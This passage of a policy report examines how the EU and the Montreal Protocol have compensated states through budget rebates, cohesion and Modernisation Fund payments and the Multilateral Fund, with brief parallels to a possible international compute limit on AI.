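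EU members set spending in one law and revenue in another, and they negotiate the two in parallel. Netzwerk EBD (2025), a German network of organisations that follow EU policy, describes the steps. The heads of government first have to agree unanimously on a common position. The Council of national ministers then adopts the spending law, which requires unanimity and the European Parliament's consent. The revenue law, known as the Own Resources Decision, also requires unanimity, and every member state must then ratify it under its own constitution. Any one of the 27 governments can therefore block the deal, and so can the national parliament in most countries.

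### How the members divide the bill

The EU's oldest source of revenue is customs duties. Member states collect them at the border, keep a share to cover the cost of collection and pass on the rest. Each state also pays a percentage of a standardised value added tax base, normally 0.3%, and a charge for every kilogram of plastic packaging that it fails to recycle. Contributions based on gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents and firms, cover the rest of the budget. The EU applies the same percentage to every state's GNI, so before any corrections a country with a tenth of the EU's income pays a tenth of these contributions.

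GNI contributions have to fill a gap of a given size, so a rebate for one state raises the bill for others. In a hypothetical example, three states, A, B and C, must raise €10 billion between them, and A then obtains a rebate of €1 billion.

| State | National income | Contribution without a rebate | With a rebate for A that all three finance | With a rebate for A that only B and C finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
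| A | 500 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| C | 200 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

If all three finance the rebate, A pays half of it back and gains only €0.5 billion. An announced rebate can therefore be about twice what the recipient saves, and it is easy to confuse gross and net figures. The total is the same in either case. If A is the richest of the three per head, the poorer states end up paying a larger share of their income than A does.

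### What the net balance leaves out

A state's net balance is what it receives from the EU budget minus what it pays in. Germany paid about €27.4 billion in 2024 and received €12.6 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutschland besteht auf Beitragsrabatt*, so its net balance was about minus €15 billion. States with a negative balance are called net contributors, and the rest are net beneficiaries.

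The figure covers only money that passes through the budget. According to Maufort's *The budgetary imbalances issue*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected in a 1998 report on EU revenue that the figure gave a partial and simplistic picture of the benefits of membership. If the EU pays for a motorway in Poland and a German firm builds it, the whole grant counts as a Polish receipt, although part of the money ends up in Germany. The German firm's other sales in Poland, which the single market makes easier, don't count.

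A net contributor is therefore not necessarily a net loser in the sense used earlier for AI agreements, meaning a state that would do better outside the agreement. A net balance doesn't measure what a state would get outside. Governments still argue about net balances because officials can calculate them to the nearest million every year, whereas they have to estimate the gain from the single market by imagining the country without it.

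### Britain's demand for a fair return

The United Kingdom joined the European Community (now the EU) in 1973, and by 1974 a new Labour government was asking for a better deal. Maufort explains that it had two complaints. Britain paid in a lot, because it had to hand over the duties on the large share of its food that it imported from outside the Community, and because its high consumer spending pushed up its VAT payments. It also got little back, because most of the budget went to farmers and Britain had few of them.

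The other leaders accepted in December 1974 that the situation was unacceptable, and in 1976 the Council adopted a correction open to any member. To qualify, a state had to meet three conditions at the same time:

- its national product per head was below 85% of the Community average;
- its product per head was growing at less than 120% of the average rate;
- its share of payments into the budget exceeded its share of the Community's national product by more than 10%.

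A state with 20% of the Community's product would have had to pay more than 22% of the budget to qualify for a refund. If its income per head was 90% of the average, it would get nothing, however much it paid. The last condition also counted only payments into the budget, so it did nothing about Britain's second complaint. No member ever met all the criteria, and the mechanism never paid anyone, even after the Council revised it in 1980. Britain first got money back that year, when the Council separately agreed to extra regional spending in the UK.

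The ten members reached a lasting settlement at Fontainebleau, France, in June 1984, after Margaret Thatcher demanded money back for Britain. They agreed that any state with a burden "excessive in relation to its relative prosperity" could receive a correction. They then gave one only to Britain, equal to about 66% of its net contribution. On a net contribution of €5 billion, the refund would be about €3.3 billion. The actual formula was much more complicated, and the Council amended it many times.

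Because the rebate refunded a fixed percentage of Britain's net contribution, it changed what the country gained or lost from every later spending decision. If Britain's net contribution rose by €1, the other members paid 66 cents of it through the rebate. But if the EU spent an extra €1 in Britain, the rebate fell by 66 cents, leaving the country only 34 cents better off. The rebate therefore gave the British government less reason to resist EU spending elsewhere, and also less reason to apply for EU money at home.

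### How other states obtained reductions

The other member states had to pay for Britain's rebate. Germany, already a large net contributor, received no rebate in 1984, but the others cut its share of the cost by a third. Spain and Portugal, which joined in 1986, had a reduction until 1991. In 1998 Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden claimed that their own balances were excessive, citing the principle agreed at Fontainebleau. At a summit in Berlin in 1999, member states agreed to cut these four countries' shares of the rebate's cost to a quarter of the normal amount.

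*Who pays for the EU budget rebates and why?* (2019), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, shows how much this discount cost the members that did not receive it. Britain's rebate averaged €5.6 billion a year between 2014 and 2018. If all 27 other members had shared it in proportion to income, each would have paid 0.044% of its GNI. Instead, the four states with the discount paid 0.011% and the other 23 paid 0.065%. It cost the 23 this much because the four accounted for roughly two-fifths of the 27 members' combined income.

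### The general rule that failed

By 2004 the European Commission thought Britain was no longer a special case. Ten mostly poorer countries had just joined, and the cost of supporting them would raise the British rebate considerably unless the formula changed. The Commission (2004) therefore proposed one rule for everyone. A state whose net payment exceeded 0.35% of its national income would get back 66% of the excess. All members would finance the refunds, up to €7.5 billion a year, in proportion to income.

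A state with a national income of €1,000 billion and a net payment of €5 billion would exceed the €3.5 billion threshold by €1.5 billion. Its refund would be 66% of that excess, or €0.99 billion. The table compares this with a refund of 66% of the whole net payment, which is roughly what Britain had. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| Net payment before any refund | Refund of 66% of the whole payment | Refund under the 2004 proposal |
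|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 5.28 | 2.97 |

The state would also have to help pay for everyone's refunds. If it had 10% of the EU's income and the refunds totalled €6 billion, it would contribute €0.6 billion, leaving a net gain of only €0.39 billion. If claims reached €10 billion and the members scaled them all down to fit under the maximum, it would receive €0.74 billion and pay €0.75 billion. The proposal would have helped states far above the threshold and done little for those just over it.

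The best-documented reason for the proposal's failure is British opposition. The proposal would have phased out Britain's rebate between 2008 and 2011. Agence Europe's *Commission proposing generalised budget correction mechanism* (2004) reported that Neil Kinnock and Chris Patten, the two British commissioners, rejected it even after their colleagues had softened it, and that the British government immediately promised to fight it. The existing revenue decision had no end date, so the rebate would continue until every member, including Britain, agreed to something else. No other country could offer Britain a rule worth as much as a refund on its whole net payment.

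The rule wouldn't have ended the bargaining, because the European Commission's accompanying draft regulation left the Council to set the threshold and the maximum refund. Members could have fought over those two numbers as they had over rebates. At a threshold of 0.30%, the state in the example would have been owed €1.32 billion instead of €0.99 billion. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, lists the procedure as lapsed or withdrawn.

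### Individual deals and lump sums

Without a general rule, the members kept making individual deals. For 2007 to 2013, Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden paid a lower percentage of their VAT base than the other members. The Netherlands also obtained a lump-sum reduction of €605 million a year and Sweden one of €150 million, both in 2004 prices. In the next period, Denmark also obtained a reduction, of €130 million a year in 2011 prices, while Austria lost its VAT discount and received €30 million, €20 million and €10 million in three successive years. Bruegel suggests these payments may have been meant to soften the loss.

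With so many corrections, it was no longer obvious who gained. Bruegel recalculated each state's contribution to the budgets the EU carried out from 2014 to 2018 as if no correction existed. Britain gained €5.08 billion a year from the corrections, the Netherlands €0.92 billion, Germany €0.75 billion and Sweden €0.32 billion. France lost the most, €2.08 billion a year, followed by Italy with €1.54 billion and Spain with €1.02 billion. Austria and Denmark had corrections of their own but still lost about 0.035% of GNI, because they paid more towards other states' reductions than they saved through theirs.

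After Britain left the EU in January 2020, some members' discounts on funding its rebate were worth nothing. The Commission had already proposed phasing out all the corrections, but EU leaders decided in July 2020 to keep them as lump sums. According to the European Commission's *Rebates*, the lump sums reduce annual GNI-based contributions until 2027 by €3.671 billion for Germany, €1.921 billion for the Netherlands, €1.069 billion for Sweden, €565 million for Austria and €377 million for Denmark. These amounts, in 2020 prices, total about €7.6 billion a year.

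Lump sums are much simpler than the British formula, and nobody has to revise them three years later when better statistics arrive. They also stay the same when a state's net payment rises, so Germany bears the full cost of any increase during the seven-year budget and has more reason than Britain had to resist one. But the amounts don't follow from any formula. The Dutch reduction is more than half the German one, although the Dutch economy is only about a quarter as large. The European Court of Auditors has complained for years that the EU has no criteria for deciding when a burden is excessive, and no procedure for checking whether a state with a rebate still qualifies or whether one without a rebate now does.

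### Do budget shares follow need or power?

Bruegel's figures suggest that members did not follow the Fontainebleau principle, under which reductions go to states that pay a lot for their level of prosperity. Most members contributed about 0.85% of GNI from 2014 to 2018, excluding customs duties. The six with sizeable rebates (Austria, Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden) paid significantly less, although they were among the richer members. Bruegel concludes that the rebates were really meant to reduce these states' large net contributions. Even by that standard, the results were inconsistent. Without corrections, Sweden and Germany would have had the same net contribution relative to income, yet Sweden received more.

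Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What Determines EU Decision Making?*, tested whether members' shares of EU spending between 1976 and 2001 reflected need or voting power. They measured need by the importance of farming and the level of income, and power mainly by the Shapley–Shubik index, which shows how often a state's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. They attributed at least 60% of the spending to power and at most 40% to need. When they allowed for states that tend to vote together, the share attributed to power rose to as much as 90%.

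These percentages are probably less precise than they look. The Community had only nine members at the start of the period and fifteen at the end, and some of them, such as Ireland and Greece, had both large farm sectors and more votes than their populations alone would justify, so it is hard to tell which brought in the money. Voting weights matter for annual budgets and farm laws, which the Council passes by qualified majority, but not for the seven-year framework or the rebates, which require unanimity. Every state has the same formal power to block a unanimous deal, so an index of voting power can't explain why the Netherlands has a rebate and Belgium doesn't. A government's willingness to use its veto may explain more, but that is difficult to measure.

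### The negotiations for 2028 to 2034

The Commission opened the current budget round on 16 July 2025 with *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future*, which proposed spending nearly €2 trillion and ending the existing rebates. Since then Cyprus and Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency in 2026, and António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, have each proposed smaller totals.

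Governments quote these totals either in current prices, which include the inflation expected up to the year the money is committed, or in constant 2025 prices, which leave that inflation out so that periods can be compared. In the table, the figures for the Commission's and Cyprus's texts and the current-price figure for the current framework come from the Council of the EU. The constant-price figure for the current framework and both of Costa's figures come from a later Council table reported in Libnanews' *EU budget*. The Irish figures are rounded and derive from ZDFheute's *Streit um EU-Haushalt*.

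| Text | Current prices, € billion | 2025 prices, € billion | Change from 2021–2027 in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current framework, 2021–2027 | 1,245.5 | 1,270.5 | |
| Commission, July 2025 | 1,984.9 | 1,763.1 | +39% |
| Cypriot presidency, June 2026 | 1,947.7 | 1,730.2 | +36% |
| Irish presidency, October 2026 | about 1,825 | about 1,622 | +28% |
| Costa, 21 November 2026 | 1,780.9 | 1,582.5 | +25% |

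Whether the budget's growth is measured in current or constant prices makes a large political difference. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, complained that under Costa's text the budget would grow by more than 40%. The increase is 43% in current prices but 25% in constant prices. Part of the growth would also go to repaying the money the EU borrowed for recovery from the pandemic. Repayments have to start in 2028, and the Commission's proposal includes €149 billion in 2025 prices for them. Without debt repayments in either budget period, the increase the Commission proposed would be about 29% instead of 39%.

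The future of the rebates has remained undecided throughout the negotiations. In November 2025 Austria asked to keep its rebate beyond 2027, according to *Single fund, overall resources, common debt* (Bonini, 2025). In December Gunther Krichbaum, Germany's minister of state for Europe, told dpa-AFX that no new framework was conceivable without some system of compensation. EU leaders put the question on hold at their summit that month, according to Agence Europe's *Rebates put on hold in negotiations for MFF 2028-2034*. The Cypriot text of June 2026 was the first to include spending figures, but it left rebates as two bracketed alternatives, "discontinued" or "maintained".

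Opposition to the rebates comes mostly from states that would have to finance them. In October, the Friends of Cohesion, a group of 17 members led by Italy and Romania that defends farm and regional funds, rejected reductions in national contributions, according to Calea Europeană's *Cursă contra-cronometru pentru bugetul UE*. Romania's president asked for an end to the rebates held by the "frugal" states, the net payers that want a smaller budget. Seven such payers are on the other side: Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Belgium. Finland and Belgium have no lump-sum rebate and help pay for the others' rebates, so the seven have a stronger common interest in a smaller budget than in larger rebates.

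In his text of 21 November, Costa tried to satisfy the payers without taking much from farmers and regions. Most of the further cuts were to industry, defence and foreign spending. He also proposed five new sources of revenue, including a 3% tax on certain digital services of large companies. He said the new and existing sources together could raise about €60 billion a year, and average national contributions would rise only from 0.80% to 0.82% of GNI. New revenue of this kind reduces the amount that governments share out according to national income, but it may create new disputes. The digital tax would fall mainly on American companies, and many governments fear Donald Trump's reaction.

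The payers thought the cuts too small. Merz said that only "corrections on the revenue side" could produce fair burden-sharing, according to The Business Times' *EU leaders’ chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026). Austria set three conditions for agreeing: a much smaller total, a stable Austrian contribution and the full rebate for all seven years, according to News.at's *EU-Budget*. Jessica Rosencrantz, Sweden's minister for European affairs, said in remarks carried by Mitk.am that either the budget had to shrink or the rebates had to grow. These options are partly interchangeable for a payer because both reduce what it pays to the EU, but a net beneficiary loses from either, since a smaller budget reduces its receipts and larger rebates raise its contributions.

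The leaders met on 26 November and gave up after more than twelve hours, cancelling the second day. Costa had tried meeting a few governments at a time, but some of the payers saw this as an attempt to split them and refused to take part. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*, citing the Financial Times, names Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria, while Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026) says that all seven stayed away. Their suspicion is understandable, because a state that accepts its own rebate has less reason to keep fighting for a smaller budget. Costa said afterwards that most members opposed further cuts and some wanted to reverse those already made, according to RMF24's *Nocny komunikat z Brukseli. Nie ma porozumienia w sprawie budżetu UE*.

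The camps are still far apart. Costa promised to consider total cuts of €220–230 billion from the Commission's figure, The Insider reported, citing Politico. That is only €16–26 billion more than in his November text, while Merz wants a reduction of several hundred billion and insists that all 27 members help finance Ukraine. Several have refused to do so, and the budget could therefore fail over an issue unrelated to rebates. The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Emmanuel Macron has said that he can't agree a deal after the end of the year because of France's presidential election in April 2027, but the Italian and Dutch prime ministers don't accept that deadline.

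### Did the rebates keep the payers in?

It is unclear whether rebates help keep net contributors in the EU. Britain had by far the largest rebate and is the only member state ever to leave, but it stayed for more than three decades after the Fontainebleau agreement. The rebate may have delayed its departure or made little difference.

The other payers were never very likely to leave over the budget. Germany's net payment in 2024 was about a third of 1% of its national income, and without the rebate it would have been a little over 0.4%. If the single market raises German income by even 0.5%, Germany gains from staying in even without the rebate. A German government that is unhappy with the budget would also lose much less by vetoing it than by leaving. The rebates therefore more plausibly secured agreement to each new budget. The 2020 decision fits this explanation well. The Commission wanted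 to phase out the corrections, but every government had a veto, and the leaders kept the corrections.

Critics say that rebates encouraged every member to bargain over its net balance instead of asking what the EU should spend money on. The timing offers some support for this, since Britain won a correction in 1984 and four more states used the principle behind it to make their own claims in 1998. Five members now have lump-sum rebates, which cover only 2021 to 2027. They have to win these again in every budget round, whereas Britain could keep its correction by refusing any change.

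However, Britain was complaining about its balance ten years before Fontainebleau, and the net beneficiaries count their receipts just as carefully, though they have no rebates to defend. Bruegel argues that payers have a reason to look at their net balance as long as much of the budget funds things that benefit some countries far more than others. The rebates probably strengthened an existing habit of counting net balances. They gave countries a precedent and wording to cite, but no criteria for settling a claim.

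The financial cost has been modest, with the five lump sums totaling a little under 5% of the current budget (both in 2025 prices). The members might have reached unanimous agreement for less, but a government that hopes for a rebate has a strong incentive to exaggerate its willingness to block the budget, so the others can't easily tell how much they need to pay.

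## How have states that stood to lose from a common policy been compensated?

The rebates went mostly to rich members that objected to how much they paid. Other states have asked for money because they expected a common policy to harm them. The EU met such demands when it admitted Spain and Portugal, created the single market and prepared a common currency, and it still does so in its emissions trading system. That system caps the quantity of emissions, so it is the closest European parallel to a compute limit. Outside the EU, the best-known case is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries are phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

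### Greece and the admission of Spain and Portugal

In the early 1980s, the European Community was negotiating to admit Spain and Portugal, and Greece expected to lose from their entry. The Greek prime minister, Andreas Papandreou, demanded special aid to help his country cope with competition from Spanish and Portuguese farm exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greek Demands Eased, Allowing Expansion*. Mediterranean regions of France and Italy feared the same competition.

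Every member had to approve the accession of Spain and Portugal, so Greece could block it alone. A document published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation records that Greece kept a general reservation on the whole enlargement until it got a satisfactory deal. Negotiations with the two countries continued, but any result was provisional. In March 1985 a member of the House of Lords asked about reports that Greece would block the British rebate rather than the enlargement (Hansard, 1985).

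Greece could veto the enlargement, but it could not stay outside while the others went ahead. It therefore compared enlargement with no enlargement, whereas a state that can only stay out of an agreement has to compare joining with being left out. By that comparison, blocking the enlargement would have done Greece little harm apart from angering its partners.

In Brussels on 29 and 30 March 1985, the leaders approved the Integrated Mediterranean Programmes and Greece lifted its reservation, according to the European Community Information Service (1985). The European Commission's *The integrated Mediterranean programmes* (1986) put the total at 6.6 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) over seven years for Greece and parts of France and Italy.

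Greece gained less than the headline figure suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported $2.87 billion in aid, about half of it for Greece, and $1.75 billion in loans. At the exchange rate these figures imply, the aid was worth about 4.1 billion ECU. Greece's share was about 2 billion ECU, less than a third of the announced total of aid and loans. Only 1.6 billion ECU of the aid was new money, and the rest came from existing Community funds.

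The leaders set Greece's compensation by bargaining rather than by an agreed calculation of what Greek farmers would lose, and Greece settled for less than it had first sought. Once Spain and Portugal joined the European Community on 1 January 1986, Greece could no longer withdraw its consent, so the other members didn't need to make the money conditional on its good behaviour.

Accounts of the programmes give different reasons for the funding. CVCE's introduction to *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2088/85 concerning the integrated Mediterranean programmes* calls them a response to Greek threats of a veto. The Penguin Companion to European Union's *Integrated Mediterranean Programmes (IMPs)* traces them to a memorandum in which Papandreou's new government complained about the terms on which Greece itself had joined in 1981. The Commission's brochure stressed that the Mediterranean regions were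 among the poorest and least developed in the Community. These explanations are compatible, since a government with an old grievance and a real development problem can also use a veto to obtain money.

### The single market and monetary union

The next payments were larger. In the Single European Act, signed in 1986, the members agreed to remove the remaining trade barriers between them by the end of 1992. Poorer members feared that their industries would lose to stronger competitors in the north, and any one of them could have blocked the Act because it changed the Community's treaties.

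The Single European Act committed the Community to reducing the gap between rich and poor regions but set no sum. In February 1988 the Community's leaders agreed to double the structural funds, which pay for regional development and training, in real terms by 1993. They negotiated the total but left its distribution largely to a statistical rule, and most of the money went to regions with an income per head below 75% of the Community average. The single market went ahead, and the poorer members stayed in it.

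The European Community also compensated its poorer members for the demands of monetary union. A country that wanted to adopt the common currency had to limit its budget deficit to 3% of its national product. Spain argued that this would squeeze the public investment it needed to catch up with northern Europe. Its prime minister, Felipe González, pressed the point hard at the Maastricht summit of December 1991, where every member again had to agree to a new treaty. In the Maastricht Treaty, the members agreed to set up a Cohesion Fund for those with a national product per head below 90% of the average, which meant Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland. A year later the leaders gave the fund 15.15 billion ECU for 1993 to 1999, with more than half intended for Spain. All four countries had adopted the euro by 2001, although Greece later admitted that its deficit had been above the limit.

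Political scientists disagree about whether this money bought consent. Andrew Moravcsik, who explains the European treaties mainly as bargains between the largest governments, treats the money as a side payment to poorer members. Gary Marks gives more weight to the European Commission, which designed much of the regional policy, and to the regional authorities that helped carry it out.

The timing supports Moravcsik's account, because both increases accompanied treaties that any poorer member could have blocked. Kauppi and Widgrén's estimate that voting power explains more of EU spending than need does also supports it. But the structural funds doubled after every member had ratified the Single European Act, when the poorer members could no longer withhold their consent. If the money was payment for that consent, they would have had to trust an earlier promise. The income threshold also sent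 money to southern Italy, although the Italian government had not demanded payment for the single market.

Most plausibly, the threat of a veto explains why the totals rose when they did, and regional policy explains where the money went. The funds are therefore weak evidence about compensation in the strict sense. The members did not measure anyone's loss from the single market, and the recipients may well have gained from it even without the funds.

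Cohesion money now has very little to do with the original bargain. According to the Council of the EU, 25 member states have moved €34.6 billion of it to newer priorities, including €11.9 billion for defence.

### Allowances for poorer members in the emissions trading system

The EU's emissions trading system has capped greenhouse gases from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and later expanded to airlines and shipping. A company must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. Governments auction many of the allowances and give others to industry for free, and companies can trade them. The total number of allowances falls each year.

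The states with most to lose were poorer members that burned a lot of coal, above all Poland. Their power companies would have to buy more allowances per unit of electricity than those in France or Sweden, and their customers had less money to cover the cost. Any one of them could block the overall climate targets, which the heads of government settle by consensus, but not the detailed rules, which the Council can pass by qualified majority. Poland threatened to block a deal before the October 2014 summit, which set the targets for 2030. The leaders then wrote the main forms of compensation into their conclusions.

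The EU compensates lower-income members partly by giving them a larger share of the emission allowances sold at auction. Governments receive 90% of these allowances according to their past emissions, which already helps countries that used to pollute a lot. The other 10% goes to 16 lower-income members. For every 100 allowances Poland receives for its past emissions, it gets another 39 to sell. Romania and Bulgaria each get another 53. Some poorer members may also give free allowances to their power stations in return for investment in modernising them.

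Each extra allowance for Poland means one fewer for other members, so the cap on total emissions stays the same. The payment also adjusts to the burden, which a fixed sum in euros would not do. If the price of an allowance doubles, Polish power companies pay twice as much for each tonne they emit, but the extra allowances that the Polish government sells are also worth twice as much.

### How the Modernisation Fund works

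The Modernisation Fund is the other main form of compensation. It receives the proceeds from 2% of all allowances for 2021 to 2030, which EU leaders originally set aside for ten states with a GDP per head below 60% of the EU average. A 2023 reform added another 2.5% of the allowances for 2024 to 2030 and admitted Greece, Portugal and Slovenia. The 13 recipients had a GDP per head below 75% of the EU average in 2016 to 2018, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and EIB announce release of €1.8 billion from Modernisation Fund*.

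A government proposes an investment, such as a solar programme or a new power line. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, checks whether it fits a list of priorities that includes renewable energy, energy efficiency and electricity networks. At least 80% of the revenue from the original allowances, and 90% of the revenue from the added ones, must go to these priorities. Other projects need further approval and can receive funding for only part of their cost.

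The emissions trading directive fixes each state's share of the allowances. The table lists these shares alongside payments from a 2026 round. The payment figures come from CDE Almería's *2 500 millones de euros de los ingresos del RCDE UE*.

| Member state | Share of the original 2% | Share of the added 2.5% | Paid in the 2026 round, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 43.4% | 34.2% | 180.0 |
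| Czechia | 15.6% | 12.6% | 516.8 |
| Romania | 12.0% | 9.7% | 636.9 |
| Hungary | 7.1% | 5.8% | 552.3 |
| Slovakia | 6.1% | 4.8% | none |
| Bulgaria | 5.8% | 4.9% | none |
| Croatia | 3.1% | 2.3% | 109.0 |
| Estonia | 2.8% | 2.1% | 44.8 |
| Lithuania | 2.6% | 1.9% | 169.0 |
| Latvia | 1.4% | 1.0% | 40.0 |
| Greece | none | 10.1% | 233.9 |
| Portugal | none | 8.6% | 81.4 |
| Slovenia | none | 2.0% | 20.2 |

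Poland has by far the largest share but received only about 7% of this round, while Romania received a quarter. A single round is a poor guide to the totals, because governments submit projects at different times. Some, including Czechia and Romania, have also moved other allowances into the fund. Even so, the table shows that governments entitled to compensation receive money only when they have projects ready. Portugal became eligible in 2024, and the fund approved its first Portuguese investment in the December 2025 round, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Modernisation Fund announces EUR 1.8 billion in new clean energy investments* (2026).

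The Modernisation Fund had made €23.2 billion available by the 2026 round. Technopolis Group's *Evaluation of the Modernisation Fund* (2026), the first evaluation, covers 194 investments that the fund had approved in 12 states by mid-2025. The fund had paid €18.9 billion towards them, about 26% of their estimated total cost of €71.7 billion, with renewable energy among the main uses. Governments and companies might have built some of these projects anyway, particularly as the price of solar power fell, so these figures don't show that the fund caused the other €53 billion of investment.

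*Glass half full* (2026), by Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups, describes the fund as one of the EU's largest sources of finance for energy investment in central and eastern Europe. The fund does not directly compensate the people who lose, so a Polish household with a higher heating bill benefits only if the new power lines and insulation eventually lower its costs.

The EU's emissions cap has held, and emissions in the sectors it covers are now roughly half their 2005 level. The compensation probably helped to get the targets agreed at EU summits. It did much less to make states comply, because EU courts already enforce the targets. A company that hands in too few allowances pays a fine of at least €100 per missing tonne and still has to make up the shortfall. Poland sued at the EU's Court of Justice to block a reform that would raise the price of allowances, and lost in 2018.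 A compute limit between rival powers would have no such court to enforce it.

### What the Montreal Protocol pays for

The Montreal Protocol had no court to enforce it, so its negotiators had to persuade states to join. Rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and useful in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries, especially China and India, expected to use far more CFCs as they grew richer. They could not veto the treaty, but they could stay out and build their own CFC industries, which would have undone much of what other countries achieved.

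The Montreal Protocol first gave developing countries a grace period before its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals applied to them, but China and India still refused to join. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. The parties planned $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

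The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs a country bears because it obeys the treaty, minus any savings. A committee has to accept them. The official list of these costs, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, includes patents and the conversion of factories, but extra running costs only for a transition period. It also includes equipment that a firm has to retire early, which resembles the stranded investment in data centres under a compute limit.

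A refrigerator factory in Nigeria shows how the sum is calculated. Gacol Nigeria used one CFC to make insulating foam and another as the refrigerant. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, proposed replacing them with cyclopentane and HFC-134a.

| Item | Cost, US$ |
|---|---|
| Investment in the factory | 532,450 |
| Extra operating cost for six months | 2,822 |
| UNIDO's overheads | 69,585 |
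| Requested from the fund | 604,857 |

The grant doesn't cover profits Gacol might have made by expanding its use of CFCs, or include a reward for agreeing to stop. The fund also limits how much it will pay for each kilogram of chemical a project eliminates. The limit for domestic refrigerators was $13.76 per kilogram, and this project cost $12.37 per kilogram.

The fund doesn't compensate foreign owners. If a foreign company had owned 40% of such a factory, the fund would have paid only 60% of the eligible cost, or about $321,000 before overheads. The fund thus tries to pay for losses within developing countries but not those of multinationals.

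The committee that approves the projects has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones (IGSD, *Replenishment Report*, 2023). If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the amount of compensation alone.

### Contributions and the dispute over needs

Governments replenish the fund every three years. They planned $240 million for the first period and agreed on $400 million to $500 million for each of the nine periods from 1994 to 2020. The budget for 2021 to 2023 was $540 million, of which $475 million was new, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). It rose to a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial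 Emissions* (2026).

The increase reflected a new task, reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and then with HFCs, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. Gacol's new refrigerant was an HFC. UNDP (2023) describes a project in Zimbabwe that is now replacing the same gas with isobutane at the Capri refrigerator factory. A fund that pays for the best substitute available at the time may have to pay for a second conversion, and a document the Ozone Secretariat published for the parties' 2025 meeting sets out terms for doing so.

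Donors can agree to pay far less than experts estimate is needed, as the latest replenishment shows. In May 2026 the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported a later, slightly lower estimate of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half the low end of either range. Of that, $360 million is new money and $335 million is unspent money carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

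Donors objected that the panel calculated the required cuts from each country's official baseline instead of its actual consumption. If a country may use 100 tonnes but uses only 80, a rule that lowers its limit to 90 doesn't force it to cut anything, but an estimate based on the limit would include the cost of cutting 10. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recorded that Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States asked the panel to use actual consumption, and that New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. Small countries had the opposite complaint. They use little of these gases but still have to train technicians and run a licensing office, so their fixed costs are high for each tonne saved.

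The large carry-over at least partly supports the donors' case. But it doesn't prove that the money wasn't needed, because a fund can also have money left when countries are slow to prepare projects, as with the Modernisation Fund.

### Was it the fund, the trade rules or the substitutes?

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, allAfrica reported. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says almost all parties have met their first targets for HFCs, and that production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023.

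By IGSD's count, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had disbursed $3.6 billion by 2023 and helped 144 countries avoid emitting greenhouse gases equivalent to more than 51 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That works out to about 7 cents a tonne. This understates the cost, because it credits the fund with every tonne, including those that trade rules, national laws and better technology would have prevented without it.

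The trade rules reduced the benefit of staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and they later restricted products containing CFCs as well. A non-member that exported refrigerators or cars to Europe or North America therefore risked losing its market. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992 and has not relied on the fund to pay for its conversions. China and India had huge domestic markets and less to fear from the trade rules at the time. The rules were already in the 1987 text, but both countries waited to join until money was promised. Their timing is the best evidence that the fund changed who joined, although the 1990 meeting also changed other terms that mattered to them, including access to technology.

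The treaty allows trade restrictions against members too. In 2025, the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a member's right to trade in a group of controlled chemicals.

Countries that joined found it so easy to comply because the substitutes were cheap. In the Nigerian project, the new chemicals raised running costs by only $2,822 in six months, less than half a percent of the grant. Once UNIDO had installed the equipment, the factory had little reason to go back to CFCs. The grace period also helped, because companies in rich countries had developed and tested the alternatives by the time developing countries needed them.

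The Kigali Amendment supports the same conclusion. The fund had approved only $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, which is little compared with what the cooling industry itself spends. Payments probably brought the largest developing countries into the treaty and funded the training and licensing offices that the rest needed. Countries also had reason to join because trade rules made it costly to stay out and they could comply cheaply by using substitutes. An agreement on compute might copy the payments and trade rules, but a developer barred from training a larger model has no substitute that does the same job at half a percent more cost.

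### When the payment rewards the pollution

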